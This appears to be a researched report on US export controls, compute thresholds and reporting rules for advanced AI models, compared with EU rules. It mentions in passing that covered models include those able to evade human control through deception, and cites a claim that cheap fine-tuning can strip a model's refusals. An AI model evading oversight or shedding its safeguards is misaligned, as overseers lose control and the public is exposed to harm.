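# Export controls and reporting rules for advanced AI models: the US approach compared with other regimes

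## How export controls and reporting duties work

An export control requires a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or gives them to a foreigner. Governments have long applied such controls to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and fast computer chips. In recent years the United States has extended them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), first to the chips that train AI models, then to the models themselves, and since November 2026 to some of the computing power that foreign customers rent over the internet. It also proposed a reporting duty, which would have required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models but not to get permission to build or sell them. The European Union, China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan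 and several US states have their own rules, some closer to licensing and others closer to reporting.

### From the control list to the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US controls on dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything physically in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as are most US-origin items anywhere in the world. The EAR also cover some foreign-made goods, if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of their value (10 percent for a few destinations, such as Iran and Cuba) or if they are the direct product of certain US technology. Published information and software mostly fall outside the EAR, which matters a great deal for AI models that anyone can download.

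An item can be subject to the EAR, as a pencil in Ohio is, without needing a license for export. To check whether one is needed, an exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for AI model weights, for example, was 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. Items not on the list are labeled EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most destinations without a license. For a listed item, the entry gives the reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether the exporter must apply for a license. License exceptions are standing permissions for exports that would otherwise need an individual license. One of them, License Exception ENC, covers much commercial encryption software.

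If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides under a stated review policy. That policy can matter as much as the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply, but they now had a real chance of approval.

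Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute behind the EAR, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal case and bar a company from exporting. An export ban may hurt a firm with customers abroad more than the fine.

### What counts as an export

US export controls cover reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, including an upload. A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, so a data center abroad can make one by turning a machine over to a different customer, even if the machine stays where it is.

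A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Compiled programs (object code) do not count.

Suppose a California company employs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Under the US deemed export rule, the company must get a license before showing the engineer technical data that would need a license to go to China, even if the data never leaves the building. An oral briefing or a site visit can also require a license, according to Boston College's compliance guide *Key Definitions*. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents (green card holders) or to certain protected persons, according to the University of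 Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. If the engineer had become a permanent resident of Canada after leaving China, the release would count as an export to Canada, and the same data might not need a license.

### Lists, end uses and letters to one company

The steps above describe a list-based control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes a technical description, such as chips above a certain performance, and anyone exporting a product that fits it has to check the destination. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), which covers advanced chips and the machines that make them, works largely this way. The exporter can read the list in advance and mainly needs to know its own product. Part of the US list follows one agreed on by the member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group.

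End-use and end-user controls depend on the customer instead. An end-user control applies to a named person or organization. The best-known list of these is the Entity List, and exporters can need a license to sell even ordinary goods to a buyer on it. An end-use control applies to an activity, as in the BIS rule of November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing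 power, added up across the chips involved. The same chip in the same data center may need no license if the customers are local. The control also applies if the data center takes on such customers later, whether or not its operator had any part in the original sale. Controls of this type can cover conduct that a list cannot describe, but they depend on what exporters know, or can be shown to have known, about what others do.

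BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), ECRA gives the Commerce Department this power over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the department has used it fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government does not publish the letters, which take effect immediately, without public comment, and often precede a public rule on the same subject. Competitors that receive no letter are not bound by it, and outsiders may have to guess at the government's reasons. Both complaints came up in June 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from two of its models. Just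 Security thought ECRA was the most likely legal basis but could not confirm this because the order was secret.

### What a reporting duty does

A license requirement means a company needs an official's approval before it acts, while a reporting duty only requires it to give the government information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for developers of very large models, defined by the amount of computation used in training, to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Once they had reported, developers could proceed. Even a test result showing that a model helped people plan cyberattacks would not by itself have delayed its release, and the government would have needed some other power to stop it. A company breaks a reporting rule by failing to report or by answering falsely, regardless of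 how safe or dangerous its model is.

Reporting does not restrain developers, but it gives the government information that licensing misses. BIS learns from license applications only about companies that want to export something controlled. A developer that trains and hosts a model in Texas and sells access from there may never have a reason to apply, and the government could first learn of the model's abilities from press reports. Officials also need to know what exists to target a license requirement well, which is an argument for collecting reports before imposing one.

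A rule can combine a license requirement with a reporting duty. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

### The three statutes

BIS cannot create any of these duties on its own authority. Three acts of Congress matter here:

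- ECRA lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of dual-use items, and for releases to foreign persons.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president put government orders at the front of a company's queue and pay for new production capacity; it also allows the government to demand information from industry, the power behind the proposed reporting rule.
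- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

ECRA is permanent. Before it was enacted, IEEPA kept the EAR in force for most of the years from 2001 to 2018 because an older export statute had lapsed. Most of the DPA, by contrast, expires unless Congress renews it. In August the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave the expiry date as September 30, 2026, and described a House bill to extend the act by five years, which had cleared committee by 41 votes to 0. Phillips (2026) reported that by mid-September the date had moved to December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that survive any lapse, and the section on gathering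 information from industry is not one of them. A DPA-based federal reporting duty for AI models would therefore last only as long as Congress kept extending the act. President Trump has cited the DPA as giving him power over dangerous AI, though experts told Phillips that nobody had tested such powers against the most advanced models.

### Why model weights are hard to control

Export controls developed around physical goods. Someone has to manufacture each chip and ship it across a border, where customs officers can inspect it. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers a computer calculates during training, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad.

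The EAR's rules on encrypted technology depend more on who can read a file than on whether it crosses a border. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But knowingly giving someone the password or key requires the same authorization as giving them the technology itself, even though no port or customs form records that access.

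A second difficulty, probably the larger one in practice, is that most people who use a model never receive its weights. They type into a website, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the answer is sent back. BIS long held that this kind of remote use is not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, and to further opinions on software that a company hosts on a US server. Foreigners could use such software freely as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

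A license requirement for weights therefore guards only against a foreign party getting its own copy. It does not stop a subscriber in another country from asking the model for help with a cyberattack. To prevent that, a government has to control access, which means identifying the users behind millions of connections. Since 2023, the US has tried both approaches at different times.

### The US steps, October 2023 to November 2026

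- October 25, 2023: BIS publishes a rule tightening the controls on advanced chips that it had introduced a year earlier.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which calls for the reporting duty.
- September 11, 2024: BIS proposes a rule to make the reporting duty regular; it never becomes final.
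- January 15, 2025: in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security creates ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models that developers have not published.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Order 14110, and three days later Executive Order 14179, from the White House (2025), makes "global AI dominance" the national policy.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
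- January 15, 2026: BIS begins reviewing some chip exports to China case by case.
- June 2, 2026: Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework for work with AI developers, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) summarizes it.
- June 12, 2026: Anthropic disables its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government orders it to suspend foreign nationals' access; the order lasts 18 days.
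- September 29, 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- November 19, 2026: the BIS rule on remote access to computing power takes effect and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091.

The White House's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed what federal agencies call AI but did not change the law. It tells them to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Engineers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the order's term is much broader. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that it covers whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make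 predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. A spam filter would qualify. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended in late November.

Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has switched to the new term. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as one about "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". BIS had controlled the same kinds of chips since 2022 as advanced computing items.

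## Training compute as a legal trigger

Many rules on AI models apply only above a certain size, which lawmakers have usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, or FLOP per second, is a measure of speed.) The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The US reporting proposal and the US license requirement both used 10^26, ten times as many. Developers calculate their own totals, so whether a rule covers a model depends on the counting method as well as the legal threshold.

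### Two ways to estimate the total

The quick method needs two facts about a model: its number of parameters, N (another name for its weights), and its number of training tokens, D (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training compute C is then roughly

C = 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from two steps the computer performs for each token. It runs the model forward to produce a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes through the arithmetic for a single layer in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official title of the AI Diffusion Rule. The forward step uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations for N parameters. The backward step takes twice as many, 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for a training set of D tokens.

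Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the US one. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D was about 10 trillion. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" language models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are a "mixture of experts" and send each token through only part of the network. For these, N should be the number of parameters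 a token passes through, which can be a small fraction of the advertised total.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. A cluster with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would pass 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and the EU threshold in under three days. The cluster would contain about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the peak speed the Commission uses for that chip, 989 trillion operations per second.

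EU providers may use either method, or another, if in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the 10^25 threshold.

### What goes into the total

The formulas are simplest for a single training run on text that people wrote. Developers now do a good deal more. After the main run (pre-training) they fine-tune the model on smaller, specialized sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Some of the data may be "synthetic", meaning that another model wrote it, and some of the work ends up in the bin. Executive Order 14110 set a number without any rules for counting toward it. The Commission's guidelines and the US control-list entry for model weights, 4E091,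 do have such rules, and they differ:

| Item | EU guidelines | US entry 4E091 (never enforced) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model count; training a separate model to score its answers does not | Counts as later training; no rule on scoring models |
| Producing synthetic data | Counts unless the data are publicly accessible | Counts if more than 10 percent of training operations use unpublished data from one model |
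| Training the model that wrote the data | Does not count | Counts if the data meet the 10 percent test and that model's weights are unpublished |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if people only learn from them | No specific rule |
| Safety tests | Do not count | No specific rule |
| Number precision | Makes no difference | No specific rule |

The US and EU totals differ most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a small model with 8 × 10^24 operations, mostly on answers from its own unpublished large model. Producing the answers took another 5 × 10^23 operations, and training the large model took 2 × 10^26. The small model's EU total is 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Its US total also includes the large model's training, which brings it to about 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the US threshold.

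The US approach is harder to evade but also harder to follow, because a developer that trained on answers from a competitor's closed model would have to add the competitor's training compute, which it usually cannot know. The US text does prevent double counting, and where several unpublished models supplied the data, the developer adds the compute of only the largest.

The Commission requires a developer that generates 100 synthetic data samples and keeps the best 10 to count the compute used to generate all 100. The same approach probably applies to part of reinforcement learning, which produces large numbers of attempts and discards many of them. But neither the Commission's annex on counting nor the notes to 4E091 explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, so developers have to reason by analogy about a stage that can use a lot of compute.

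Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a developer can get through more operations per second by doing some of its training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, so after the switch a given total takes less chip time to reach, but the total doesn't change. TPP, the US measure of chip performance, does adjust for the length of the numbers.

Both texts also cover companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if its own training exceeds a third of the original compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. Under 4E091, a model built on published weights stayed outside the control unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations. The Bureau of Industry and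 Security gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule, and never had to resolve the discrepancy.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A regulator that wants to act before a model's release needs something it can measure before release. Nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists, but developers fix a "compute budget" before training starts, as BIS noted in its rule. A recital of the AI Act similarly says that companies have to reserve the hardware in advance, so they know early whether they will exceed a compute threshold.

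Compute also roughly tracks a model's ability. BIS cited a general consensus that, for a fixed model design, more compute goes with better performance, and it called compute "a reasonable proxy". The European Commission gave a more practical reason for using compute. It thought it impossible to list every task that makes a model "general-purpose", whereas compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a company can easily estimate. The Commission also called this number an imperfect proxy.

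A compute threshold's link to cost may be its most useful feature politically. Passing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent utilization. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is around $140 million for one run, and a tenth of that for 10^25. Few universities or small companies can spend that much, so a high threshold excludes them without a written exemption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats such thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. It notes that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a sharp boundary.

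*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favors being able to pause AI development, also argues that a limit on compute, unlike one based on observed abilities, can take effect before a dangerous ability appears.

### Where the figures came from

The US threshold of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The strongest public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore covered only the next generation of models. In September 2024, BIS used the order's technical conditions in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS expected to update the conditions as technology advanced and asked for comments.

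The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the fullest official explanation of the 10^26 threshold when it introduced the license requirement in January 2025. It reasoned that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing because companies already stored those models' weights all over the world and foreign developers had comparable models. Government experts also agreed that models at 10^26 would make dangerous activities significantly easier. A threshold based on what could still be controlled might differ from one based on danger.

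The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also dates from 2023, but it is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The EU rules therefore covered the best models of the day, which the White House threshold excluded.

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins. These models are far smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none, so the general US threshold would have missed them all. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The lower threshold therefore applies to academic scientists whom the general threshold does not cover.

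In the EU, training compute above 10^23 operations is one sign that a model is "general-purpose", together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The AI Act's recitals mention models with at least a billion parameters, and the Commission looked up the training compute of eight widely used models of about that size, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A working paper earlier in 2025 had suggested a threshold of 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its first examples were academic or nonprofit research models, which it did not think the law should cover. The criterion can misclassify models in either direction. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose.

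### How many models pass each line

In July 2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number likely to be above that threshold at 324 or more, so the EU's general-purpose category includes many models.

Epoch's list of models above 10^25 runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not confidently rule them out. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Grok-3 was the first model known to pass the US threshold, in February 2025, a month after BIS published its license requirement and 16 months after the executive order.

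The number of models above these thresholds should grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the leading developer can reach would be commonly passed within a few years. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with a range of roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months.

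All of these counts are estimates, because many developers no longer publish the size of their training runs. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, although xAI had released that model in July 2025. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. When a company discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose true compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. An outsider can identify a model far above a threshold but cannot reliably tell whether a model near it has crossed, so for those models a regulator depends on the company's own records.

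### What compute misses

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both remarks, repeats much of her argument, and groups the problems under a few headings.

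As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. In Epoch's check, for example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 had used 1.0 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model that had used 4.6 × 10^24. Some of that gap is noise, since the method erred in the other direction for the largest Llama 3 model. But if the compute needed for the same performance halved each year (an illustrative rate), an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would fall below the US threshold within a year. It would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2028 and fall below the EU threshold in 2029.

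Training compute thresholds also miss the compute used when people run a model. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can have a model try many times and keep the best result. Both can raise performance without adding to the training total. This is why Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their test scores. Epoch also estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level.

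Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of their ability comes from larger models, but if a provider did distill such a model from a larger one, the larger model's training compute would not count toward the smaller model's total under the EU guidelines.

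Fine-tuning is the route that needs the least compute. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In a copy of Executive Order 14110 annotated for the think tank CNAS in 2023, Paul Scharre wrote that training a foundation model cost tens of millions of dollars, while a modification costing a few hundred dollars could remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Such a modification would fall far short of the EU's one-third test for modifiers. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

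These objections give strong reason to doubt that a model below the compute threshold is safe, but less reason to doubt that one far above it deserves attention. The largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models, and better methods also help the companies with the most compute.

### Compute as a first filter

In the best-known reply to Hooker, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accepted that she had raised some relevant problems but thought she had misdescribed the laws and expected too much of compute thresholds. They thought a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and that other evidence should decide what happens next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees. It treats compute as a less direct guide to risk than a model's abilities, which are themselves only a rough guide. It advises against using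 compute thresholds directly for high-stakes decisions and praises both the US order and the EU act for mostly avoiding this.

So the two camps disagree more about the consequences of crossing the threshold than about the number itself. If crossing it only means filing a report or running tests, the developer of a harmless model has some extra paperwork. The EU also allows corrections in both directions. A provider can use actual or forecast test results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and safeguards do not count in its favor. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

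The US license requirement is harder to defend on these grounds. Under 4E091, exporting the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations required a license, and BIS would presume denial for most destinations. That is close to the high-stakes use that defenders of compute thresholds warned against. BIS did account for ability in one way, by exempting any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. It reasoned that no one would have a reason to steal a model less capable than one they could download.

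### Whether to raise or lower the line

A compute threshold can reasonably be meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger or to cover the leading models, but one number cannot do both for long. For the first aim, the threshold should fall over time, because better methods let developers reach that level of danger with less compute. For the second, it should rise about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs.

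Officials have mostly let the threshold rise as the leading models improve. The AI Act defines the relevant abilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", which the European Commission does not read as a fixed level. Under the US exemption, the effective threshold would also have risen without a new rule as published models improved, and BIS specified that the number should not come down when methods became more efficient. The drawback is that a model of a given ability drops out of the rules while remaining just as dangerous, on the theory that it will soon be available everywhere anyway.

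The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this power as a model for others and suggests that a panel of experts should review the thresholds regularly. The Commission has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the threshold remains 10^25.

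### Testing abilities or counting money

An alternative to a compute threshold is to regulate models by what they can do. The US executive order of June 2026 does this for cyber abilities, with a classified threshold. A test of ability catches an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, and it exempts a large model that has no dangerous abilities. But someone has to build the test, run it on a finished model, and make sure that the results reflect the model's full ability. Companies also cannot plan around a classified threshold, whereas they can estimate their training compute with simple arithmetic. The Commission may use benchmarks, or standard tests, to decide which models count as general-purpose, and BIS promised to consider alternatives to compute as they became available.

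A law can also use training cost as a trigger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Adding a cost test keeps a fixed compute threshold from applying to small companies as chips get cheaper, but it doesn't extend the law to the inexpensive, capable models that worry Hooker.

A law can also base coverage on the developer's total AI spending or revenue. A company that spends billions on research would then be covered whether it made one huge model or ten small ones. It would gain little by keeping a training run just under a compute threshold, and distilling models in-house would no longer help it escape the law. A spending test would still miss a newcomer with a small budget and a dangerous model, perhaps built on weights that somebody else published, for the same reason that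 a compute threshold does.

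## The US reporting rule for dual-use foundation models, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were building, or showed an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent one compulsory survey and then proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule.

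### What the order required

The official text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (finding patterns without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Examples include making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards against such uses.

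Since a developer cannot test for such abilities before training, the order set interim technical conditions that would apply until Commerce wrote its own. The thresholds for models were 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for biological sequence data. On a literal reading, a developer could have to report a protein model with three billion parameters even if the model did not meet the definition.

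A developer had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected them;
- the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behavior), and what it had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

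Section 4.2 did not require developers to test their models. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report, which gave companies a reason not to test. The effect was probably small at the time. Bullock (2024), defending the later BIS proposal in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the leading labs already shared some safety information voluntarily.

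Owners of large computing clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. Under the interim definition, this requirement covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### The survey of January 2024

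BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the start of the new reporting requirement in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

BIS has long used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to survey industries that matter for defense, and according to Bullock it had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. But each of those surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". A company's answers in January 2024 would not have included plans it drew up that March for a larger model.

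### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to make the reports regular. The proposed rule (89 Fed. Reg. 73612) would have added a section on AI to BIS's existing regulations on industrial surveys. BIS allowed one month for comments.

The draft applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It covered universities and nonprofits as well as businesses. A French company training a model in France would not have had to report it.

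BIS kept the order's main threshold but changed several of the conditions around it:

| Trigger | Order, October 2023 (interim) | BIS draft, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No trigger in the draft; BIS planned a separate survey |
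| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

So the draft dropped the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. BIS still planned to collect information on those models, but not through the quarterly system.

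The faster network requirement excludes some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition brings in companies that link machines in several buildings. The change from "model" to "training run" may have mattered more. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not say whether successive stages counted as one run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the main stage and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have exceeded the order's threshold but arguably not the draft's.

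Companies would have filed notices by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each covering the next six months. For example, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations for August would have had to include it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to resubmit answers that BIS found incomplete and seven days to clarify answers, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. After its last qualifying activity, the company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

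Even with the six-month look-ahead, companies could have started some training runs before reporting them. A company that decided on April 20 to start a run in June, for example, would first have reported it on July 15.

The first notice could be very short, since the substance came in the answers to BIS's questions. The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but the draft said they "may not be limited to" those subjects, so BIS could change them as models changed without writing a new rule. Bullock saw this flexibility as a large part of the proposal's value, but it also meant that companies could not tell from the regulation what they would eventually have to disclose.

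BIS promised to treat all answers as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA, which bars the government from publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. The draft rule set no penalty amounts of its own. Bullock writes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying, which is the main difference between the rule and the labs' voluntary promises.

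BIS expected the burden to be light. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The proposal relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and Congress never passed a law specifically requiring AI developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 705 lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The president delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and the department passed it on to BIS.

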